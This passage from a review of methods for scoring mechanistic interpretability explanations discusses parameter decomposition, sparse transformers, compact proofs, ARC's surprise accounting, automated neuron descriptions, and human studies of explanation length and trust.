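Without the adversary, the search returned only six parts, nearly all from the same two pathways. They gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's. They even worked for "The lady lost". But when the adversary could bring back other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six parts promote "her" but do not suppress the pathways that lead to other words.

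For "The prince lost", the search with the adversary found 160 parts, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence. The small version again had six parts. Those that carried gender were active for both men and women, and when these six were used on the princess sentence, the model predicted "his". The model may therefore predict "his" unless something marks the person as female.

The six-part explanation is the one a person could read, but it omits most of what the prediction depends on. Even the 150-part version is incomplete, because the adversary could still lower the probability of "her" to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all of it. Many earlier circuit studies searched without an adversary, so they may also have found circuits that are too small.

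#### Editing one part by hand

If a part does what its description says, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a part that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby words less than the hand edit but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers admit that they chose the task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons. The edit is good evidence that they understood those parts, but it gives little reason to prefer hand edits when training examples are available.

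### Training a network to have few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every unit outside it was fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary ("dense") model with the same loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

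The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and the second to copy its type. A person can check the whole explanation. The four main components have only 41 connections in all, so someone might find the circuit without starting from the task.

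Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far and produces two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than a good score on the inputs used to find the circuit.

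These examples are favourable, however, because Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for their simple-looking circuits. They spent about a day on each. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable. But the researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a competitive model.

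Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate internal values between the two. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon. They call these results preliminary.

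A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have a describable role, far more than in dense models. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which raises the total for any sparse model, so the result for nonzero weights is more informative. A weight can still take part in several circuits and contribute differently to each.

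### When several explanations fit

More than one circuit can pass all these tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises this as the question of whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, that is, whether the evidence singles out one explanation.

Suppose a lender's network contains both network A and network B and approves a loan if either one does. Keeping only A's units reproduces all eight decisions, and so does keeping only B's. The adversary cannot rule out either circuit, because A and B always agree and bringing back some or all of the other network never changes a decision. Someone who wants the shortest circuit would have to choose one and leave out a mechanism that the lender's network has.

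A similar problem arises when researchers match a network to an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a theory of such matches as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. In this theory, a map links the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables. The match is good if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network.

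In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof relies on assumptions they consider reasonable. A complicated enough map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. For example, the original loan unit never computes "savings or guarantor", but a map could compute it from the unit's inputs, making it look like one of the network's variables.

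Researchers usually reply by allowing only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store features as directions. This would exclude the false variable in the loan unit, because no weighted sum of savings and guarantor gives 1 when either or both are present and 0 when neither is. In network B, the variable is the output of one unit, so a linear map finds it. But if a network stores something nonlinearly, linear maps will miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this restriction, researchers have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

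One option based on description length is to count the bits in the map as part of the explanation. The interpretation term in Gauderis and colleagues' measure could serve this purpose. A map with the algorithm hidden inside it would then make the explanation long. However, the length would depend on the language used to write the map, and two explanations could still be equally long.

Parameter decomposition instead builds explanations only from the network's own weights. Any combination of parts is then a possible setting of the original network, so the explanation depends less on an outside assumption about how the network stores features. This has not produced a unique answer either. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their method several times from different random starting points and matched each part to the most similar one in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity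 was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training, and 0.48 for the output directions alone. Transcoders trained on final predictions scored 0.35–0.44 on their output directions, but per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81.

Stable results can still be wrong. Transcoders score high on stability, but they also split features. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be a space of equally good and faithful decompositions. If so, it makes sense to ask whether an explanation is faithful, but not whether it is the only faithful one. Having several faithful explanations is less troubling when they differ only in level of detail, as with the Clock and the Pizza, than when they predict different effects of an intervention.

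### Short parameters and short computations

Even a unique and perfectly faithful list of parts would not fully explain the network, because it would omit how the parts interact. The diagrams of the "her" prediction show how strongly one part influences another on a particular sentence. They cannot be used to calculate the output, because they reduce each influence to a single number and leave out the nonlinear steps between parts. If two parts feed the same unit and that unit is near its threshold, each part's effect depends on the other. With 150 parts there are 11,175 possible pairs, so describing the interactions could take far more space than listing the parts. An early analysis by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests that the interactions are simpler than the worst case, though they say the evidence is far from definitive.

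They acknowledge that a short description of the parameters used on an input is "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation. They also have no reason to think that rank and frequency are the best proxies for how simple a part is. Nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

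## Scoring an explanation by what it proves or predicts

Without a general measure of how simple a computation is, researchers can judge an explanation by how useful it is. Someone who understands a network should be able to work out facts about its behaviour with less effort than running the network on every input. Three scores based on this idea measure how short a proof the explanation allows, how much surprise it removes, and how well a reader can use it to predict the network's internal values.

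### From an explanation to a proof

Suppose a lender wants a guarantee that the loan network follows the rule "income and (savings or guarantor)". Running all eight applicants through the network would prove it, but someone who knows that all three weights are positive can prove it with four sums. Savings and a guarantor add up to only 2, so the network must refuse all four applicants without income. This proves that the network follows the rule in at least 50% of cases. Income and savings add up to 3, so the network approves both applicants who have these two assets, and the guarantee rises to 75%. Two more sums, for income with a guarantor and for income alone, bring it to 100%.

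Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

The networks have a single attention head. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1, then copies what it attends to. For the sequence 5, 9, 2, 7, the 9 gets about twelve times as much attention as the 7, so the output is 9.

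To turn this into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that calculate a minimum accuracy from a network's weights, and proved that this minimum never exceeds the true accuracy. The full proof is that general argument plus a record of running the program on one network. The record is by far the longer part, so they measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

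| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| run all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| also use the simple pattern of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| the same, without a trick for adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because the output depends on a weighted average over the numbers in the sequence. If the network is correct on simpler sequences such as 5, 9, 5, 7 and 2, 9, 2, 7, it must also be correct on 5, 9, 2, 7. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

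Shorter proofs give looser guarantees because they cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. This resembles ablation with the most harmful replacement values possible, so the explanation's faithfulness affects the score. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern.

The last two rows of the table show that mathematical skill also affects the score. If y is between 0 and 1, the sum of y and −y is always 0. But someone who minimizes each term separately gets 0 and −1, and concludes that the sum could be as low as −1. The trick moves the shared part of one term into the other before taking the worst cases, which doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation. The researchers knew where to apply it because they understood which parts of the network barely vary,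 but two people with the same understanding could still get different scores.

A tight guarantee alone is not evidence of understanding, since brute force gives the tightest one. The score rewards guarantees that are tight and take little compute to verify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend it for grading any kind of mechanistic explanation because it measures both accuracy and simplicity. But Gross and colleagues admit that they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from their proofs.

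### Using proofs to compare explanations

Proofs can help when researchers disagree about how a network works. Two earlier studies attributed different algorithms to the same kind of network, one that works out the combined result of two rearrangements, such as shuffling five cards one way and then another. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure in the weights that both studies had missed and that partly reconciles their accounts.

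Their verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network. It calculates how much the idealised network favours the right answer, and how far the real network's outputs could be from the idealised network's. If the first amount is larger than the second, the real network must be right too. The guarantee has to be valid even when the explanation is false. Otherwise, the explanation "the network is always right" could get a perfect score.

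For five objects, the new explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. With only the earlier explanations, the researchers could not get any useful guarantee. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete. The results for the other 55% of networks are harder to interpret, because a weak guarantee can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the proof is too pessimistic.

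*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) similarly criticizes earlier work on the Pizza procedure for describing one part of the network by listing its output for every input. Such a list is exact, but it compresses nothing and becomes infeasible when there are many inputs. The paper instead treats the units in that part as approximating an integral. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues note that the time needed to bound the network's error then grows only in proportion to the network's size.

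### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to proofs for larger networks is that small errors accumulate. In the networks that find a maximum, the product of four matrices determines attention. Simplifying this product causes little error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix separately, which takes less computation, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

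*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) runs into the same problem in a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to rebuild the values in many layers. The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof, so that nobody has to write a new one by hand for every network. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

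εₗ ≤ K·εₗ₋₁ + (new error in layer l),

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers, the bound is 0.01 · (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, although the individual errors add up to only 0.1.

Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. The proof approximates each neuron using only its strongest feature, which on average accounts for 30% of the total strength of the features acting on it. The researchers therefore trained the crosscoder with a penalty that concentrates each neuron's input on one feature, which raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in rebuilding the layers' values. In one layer, the strongest features alone retained 63% of the benefit of the full reconstruction with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% without it.

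This gives a meaningful guarantee for single feedforward layers, but not for the whole model. Proofs that cover a whole network still concern one-layer toy networks. The networks that find a maximum have only 8,320 weights.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must rule out every harmful interaction between parts, including those nobody has reason to expect. Proving that something has no hidden pattern is hard. For example, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π, although mathematicians expect that it does.

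ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. These give an estimate based on the assumption of no structure, which is revised whenever someone points some out. For example, no one knows of a pattern in the digits of π, so the best guess is that one digit in ten is a 0. That guess would change if someone found a pattern, whereas a correct proof never needs revising.

Researchers already reason this way about circuits. In an image network, an early neuron that detects curves may feed a later one that also detects curves. Proving that the later neuron responds to curves would require showing that no other neuron cancels the signal. In practice, researchers assume that none does unless they find one. For the networks that find a maximum, ARC's heuristic estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees. But the estimate is not a guarantee, and it could be badly wrong if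 a network has structure that nobody has noticed.

To score a heuristic explanation, ARC adds two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The score is the sum of two quantities, and a lower total is better. The first is the number of bits needed to account for everything in the explanation that happened to work out. The second is how unlikely the behaviour still seems given the explanation.

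ARC's example is a circuit with eight yes/no inputs. Its top and bottom halves each combine the same inputs using seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random but outputs "true" for all 256 possible input combinations.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
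| none | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| the last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is as likely to be true as false, so each of the 256 outputs has 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three-quarters of the time. Noticing the final OR gate takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

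The pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits, one for each pair of matching wires. It makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of "true" to 78.125%. By itself, this reduces the surprise by barely more than the 15 bits needed to describe the pattern. But matching up the AND and OR gates as well shows that the bottom half is always the opposite of the top half. One of them is always true, so the final OR gate always outputs "true" and no surprise remains.

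The score resembles the two-part code, but the two can favour different answers. The two-part code favours "always true", because that is the shortest description of the circuit's outputs. Surprise accounting scores explanations of why this particular circuit always outputs "true", which that description doesn't provide.

The number of bits depends on the starting assumptions, which someone has to choose, as with description length. ARC counts 1 bit for the final OR gate because it treats AND and OR as equally likely. If nine gates in ten were normally OR, noticing this one would take only 0.15 bits.

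ARC also has a criterion for when to stop looking for a better explanation. Building a circuit or training a network selects it from many that would not have behaved this way, and this selection can be measured in bits. If the total surprise is no greater than that number of bits, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, even a lookup table can be a full explanation if the network has only memorised its answers.

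### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family that reads a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

| Length of sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | fully |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less fully |
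| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partly |

The smallest network has to pick the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It compares its scores for the two positions, which differ by a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048.

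The explanation takes 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the first four regions, and 11 for each of the two near-matches. It predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Training probably had to produce the near-matches, so ARC thinks 40 bits is about the lowest possible total.

Checking six regions one by one is close to brute force, as ARC acknowledges. It counts as full understanding here only because the network is so small. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for a deeper network the same approach would produce surprise far exceeding the number of bits in the weights.

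The network with 432 parameters has 16 internal neurons, and ARC has worked out what five of them do. One tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest number when one recent entry is left out. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. Knowing a good way to do the task is therefore not enough to explain how the trained network does it or why it fails about one time in twenty. Language models can easily do the same task, so ARC considers understanding these small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models.

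### Estimating behaviour without sampling

ARC now focuses on a more modest test, whether an estimate calculated from a network's weights is at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The estimate counts as "mechanistic" only if it does not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

Suppose a lender has a million possible applicants and the network approves all 100 that someone tries. Sampling suggests that it approves nearly everyone. A mechanistic estimate that starts from 50% would count the 100 known approvals and leave the rest at 50%, which gives 50.005%. Only a reason based on the weights would justify a higher estimate. This makes sense if the network might behave well on common inputs and badly on rare ones that a sample would miss, though it seems perverse for ordinary lending.

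*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a way to estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running it on any inputs. The method starts with the average, spread and finer details of the input distribution, and calculates how each layer changes them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, because the researchers had not optimised their code.

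These networks have about 330,000 weights, far more than those in AlgZoo, but they are untrained. In a trained network, specific details of the distribution can matter much more, and the method needs information about which ones to track. The paper conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can match any other estimate if it can also use a record of how training chose the weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes some progress on trained two-layer networks. However, an ARC researcher writes in a personal account of the work that the organisation does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding and using such structure, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

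Even if ARC's approach succeeded completely, it might not give people an explanation they could read. The calculation produces an accurate number, but its intermediate steps are statistics about hundreds of units. ARC says its approach is "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

### Letting a reader predict a neuron

Another way to test an explanation is to give it to a reader and see what the reader can predict. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used the language model GPT-4 as the reader. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the procedure. GPT-4 first sees text marked with how strongly one neuron in the older model GPT-2 responds to each token, and writes a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then simulates the neuron by predicting its responses from that description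 alone. The score measures how well the predictions match the real responses.

The researchers applied this to all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 descriptions (about one in 300) scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the neurons with good descriptions were not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt. Scores were lower for neurons in larger models.

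Part of the problem is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so later work describes the features of sparse autoencoders instead. Because there can be millions of these features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* automates both writing and scoring the descriptions, and adds five new ways to score them.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports a recent result for the 33-million-parameter story model. GPT-4o described each feature from examples, then judged which new examples fitted the description. It recognised 88% of the examples that activated the feature (the sensitivity) and rejected 92% of those that did not (the specificity). The paper takes both measures from Anthropic's 2024 study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model.

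These scores are far better than those for GPT-2's neurons, but the tests are not comparable. Simulation requires a prediction for every token, while GPT-4o only had to separate the examples that activate a feature most strongly from those that don't activate it at all, which can be much easier. Suppose a unit in a lender's network outputs 2 for two applicants with both savings and a guarantor, 1 for four applicants with just one of them, and 0 for two applicants with neither. The description "has both savings and a guarantor" gets a perfect score if the test uses only the 2s and 0s. If the test includes all eight applicants, the description identifies only two of the six who activate the unit, so its sensitivity falls to 33%.

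The same study also shows that a good score can depend very little on faithfulness to the network. Its figures come from a crosscoder trained with a strong penalty on interactions. When the crosscoder was trained without the penalty, GPT-4o could predict its features about equally well, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 91%. But the crosscoder with the penalty was a much worse account of what the model does. In the layer the researchers examined most closely, it preserved only half as much of the model's performance as the one without.

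It also helps to repeat the test on a network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. A unit in such a network may respond mainly to one word, so a description that names the word would predict the unit's responses well even though the network has learned nothing.

The score does not penalise length either, so a description that lists every word the neuron responds to could score well. Bills and colleagues avoided this by asking for short descriptions, but noticed that many were too broad. The score also depends on which model writes the description, since more capable models write descriptions that score higher.

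An explanation can correctly predict when a neuron is active without identifying what causes the activity or what effect it has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The explanation "responds to full stops" would get the same score in either case.

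## Whether shorter explanations help people

Language models can score thousands of neuron descriptions cheaply, but only experiments with people can establish whether shorter explanations are easier to use. In experiments so far, shorter explanations have saved people time and made models easier to predict, but there is little evidence that they help people notice when a model is wrong.

### Reading time and accuracy

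In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people online to use rules that a machine-learning system had supposedly learned about aliens. Some participants saw rules about the aliens' food and others about their medicines. Participants could not rely on what they already knew because the rules concerned aliens. They had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation, or work out whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference.

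The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied them in several ways. The table shows the average effect on the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| one more term in each line's output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| one more new concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| concepts spelled out in the rules instead of named and defined separately | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
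| conditions repeated once more | +1.9 seconds (not significant) | +0.9 seconds (not significant) |

A new concept was a combination of conditions that several rules used. For example, a lender's rules might share "savings or guarantor". Defining the concept separately added a line, but each line took only about a second, which explains little of the delay. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan. The slower format can still have the shorter description length, as it did when "savings or guarantor" got its own symbol in the language for loan rules.

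None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people may have coped with harder rules by taking longer. The evidence is weaker for length than for concepts, because length had a significant effect in only one of the two settings. (This was food according to the paper's text, but apparently medicines according to its table.) The analysis kept only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who can already use such rules.

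The type of question mattered more than the length of the explanation. In the experiments on length, questions about a changed fact took people 14 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, while lengthening the explanation from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9 seconds. People also answered questions about a changed fact less accurately. A refused loan applicant who wonders whether savings would have helped is asking this type of question.

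An earlier study by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found that longer explanations took people more time, but length affected accuracy much less than it affected time. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), undergraduates took less than half as long to use credit-card rules in a new, concise format as rules from two older methods, and the new format was among the most accurate. But the methods produced different rules, so length may not be the only reason. Lage and colleagues also cite a study of credit scoring in which people were more accurate with decision tables than with other formats. A table of all eight loan applicants is much longer than the rule "income and (savings or guarantor)", but a reader only has to find the right row.

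### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, a model that adds up weighted features. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others did not, but everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices.

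People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its outputs. But their own estimates of apartment prices were no closer to the model's than those of people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following the model more closely would have helped on typical apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who could not, even though it caused the error. The researchers found this with New York prices and again when they scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

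The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout, and that working out the model's price first anchored people's own estimates. In their third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the weights did no worse than the others. In the fourth, people who saw the weights did worse again, but the difference essentially disappeared when participants received a warning that the apartment was unusual.

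The number of features had little effect on whether people corrected the model's mistakes. However, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the least accurate estimates for typical apartments. This comparison was unplanned, but it suggests that displays of a model's workings should be short.

The experiments covered one task and one kind of model, and included no experts. Participants with the two-feature model could still see all eight facts about each apartment, so they may have thought the model ignored too much.

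### Checking what people conclude

People often look at a few explanations and draw a general conclusion about the model. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, turn such conclusions into rules that a computer can check. A rule states which features it covers and the range in which their attributions should fall. It has three scores:

coverage = share of all features to which the rule applies,

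validity = share of those features whose attributions fall in the stated range,

sharpness = 1 − probability that a randomly chosen attribution falls in that range.

Sharpness is needed because anyone can reach 100% validity by stating a range that includes every possible value.

The researchers tested this on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.479. Someone might conclude that more positive words always have values at least this high.

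| Rule | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| more positive words have values of at least 0.479 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| more positive words have values of at least −0.01 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |
| nine rules for different kinds of word | 100% | 89.4% | 26.2% |

The conclusion is wrong for almost every word it covers. Widening the range makes it valid but nearly uninformative. Even the nine rules, which took the researchers about three hours to write, are only a modest improvement on guessing, because their ranges are so wide that a random attribution would fall inside them about 74% of the time.

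A short summary can be better than a long one. Zhou and colleagues wrote 11 rules to summarize a network that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Their rules were 90.0% valid on new data and covered every word. An automatic method produced over 2,000 rules, one for each word it had seen. At about the same sharpness, those rules were 84.4% valid and covered 82.3% of the words.

Zewe (2022), in *Unpacking black-box models*, suggests using the scores to look for gender bias, for example by testing the rule that male pronouns raise a model's output and female pronouns lower it. But ExSum checks rules against attributions from SHAP or LIME, not against the network itself. As the loan example showed, lenders with different policies can have the same Shapley values, so someone could have a perfectly valid rule and still not know which policy a lender uses.

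### Scoring a text by the questions it answers

*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) proposes a score, the Degree of Explainability, that can be computed without human readers. It measures how well a text answers basic questions, such as "why", "how" and "what", about a list of topics. The list might include "the result of the application" and "the factors to consider for changing the result".

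A program splits the text into short statements and removes near-duplicates. A language model then turns each statement and each question into a list of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists measures how relevant the statement is to the question. If Q is the set of question types, A the set of topics and p the relevance of a statement, the average score is

DoX = 1/(|Q|·|A|) · Σ p,

where the sum covers every question about every topic and every statement about that topic with a relevance of at least 0.15. For topics related to heart disease, the sentence "angina happens when some part of your heart does not get enough oxygen" scores 0.29. It does well on "why" and "how" but gets 0 for "who" and "when". A sentence about a journal accepting an article scores 0 throughout.

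When Sovrano and Vitali removed the explanations from a system that assesses loans and one that predicts heart disease, the scores fell from 1.52 to 0.46 for loans and from 1.49 to 0.53 for heart disease. They then reused two earlier user studies with 192 participants in total. In each study, some people saw only a page with the model's output and a standard explanation, while others could also consult more than 50 web pages about the subject. The extra pages raised the scores from 1.19 to 18.75 for loans and from 0.21 to 21.59 for heart disease, and people who had them did significantly better on a quiz.

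These results are weak evidence for the score, because the reported tests use only the questions that the standard page could not answer. Giving people pages that contain the answers should obviously help. Many of the questions, such as "What is LDL?", were not about the model. Each system also had only two score levels, too few to establish Sovrano and Vitali's hypothesis that quiz results rise in proportion to the score.

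The score measures how informative an explanation is, not whether it is true. Sovrano and Vitali say that it assumes the text is correct, and their peer-reviewed paper, *How to Quantify the Degree of Explainability* (2022), notes that an explanation can be good but wrong. For example, "The lender refused the loan because the applicant has no children" answers a "why" question about the loan network, even though the network has no information about children. The score is objective in that anyone who uses the same text, topics and language model gets the same number, but it need not depend on the network.

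Sovrano and Vitali's score generally rises as a text gets longer, because it adds up relevant statements instead of averaging them. They argue that the sum is necessary for comparing texts of different sizes. Summing makes the score more useful for checking whether documentation covers a subject than for choosing a short explanation.

### Whose effort to measure

The same number of bits can take one reader much more effort than another. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, but only for someone who knows the three American agencies. Similarly, a credit analyst may see at once what "2·income + savings + guarantor ≥ 3" means for an applicant, while the applicant has to work it out.

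Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people's behaviour should define what counts as interpretable, and that a regulator, a data scientist and a manager may need different explanations. This is the main argument for including the audience in a measure of concision. For example, in their experiments, showing lay participants the model's weights made them worse at correcting its mistakes, but the researchers had used the same weights to work out which apartments the model would overprice.

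Leaving the audience out avoids user studies, which are expensive and give results that change with the sample. Sovrano and Vitali add that people don't necessarily perform better with systems they prefer and trust more. A measure based on readers could also change as they gained experience, even if the explanation and the network stayed the same. But leaving readers out still requires some judgement about what they need. Sovrano and Vitali give all question types equal weight because they consider any other choice subjective. This makes "where" as important as "why" for someone refused a loan, which is hard to defend.

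A reasonable compromise is to specify the audience in advance. Lage and colleagues gave every participant the same dictionary, which listed, for example, the foods that were grains. A measure could include a similar list of the concepts its intended reader already knows, and count only the bits needed to explain the rest. Two people who used the same list and language would get the same length. Experiments would still be needed to measure how much effort those bits take. The list also would not help with concepts that nobody can learn, which are rare under the assumption of explanatory optimism.

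### Trust without better judgement

A short, plausible explanation might make people trust a model more without helping them judge it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two weights were slightly more confident in the model (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale) than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Those who saw the weights were also worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment.

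However, the extra confidence did not make people follow the model more closely on typical apartments, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the repeat experiment. The warning about unusual apartments helped even though the explanation stayed the same. This suggests that people had overlooked the odd layout rather than ignored it because of the simple model.

Long explanations may make overtrust more likely. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of medical decision aids in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely too much on the system. Short explanations, or none, prevented this but reduced trust. Fürnkranz and Kliegr (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, argue that longer rules can be more convincing than shorter ones, other things being equal. They collected about 3,000 judgements online to examine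 this and relate the results to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more likely than one of them alone. For example, "has savings and a guarantor" may sound more plausible than "has savings", although it can never be true of more people.

The experiments with apartments and aliens give little evidence about explanations that are short, plausible and false, because every explanation in them was exactly true to the model. Explanations of neural networks usually come with no such guarantee. To test whether false explanations mislead people, an experiment would have to include some and measure whether people still make good decisions when the model is wrong. Measuring people's stated confidence would not be enough, because it can change without their decisions changing.
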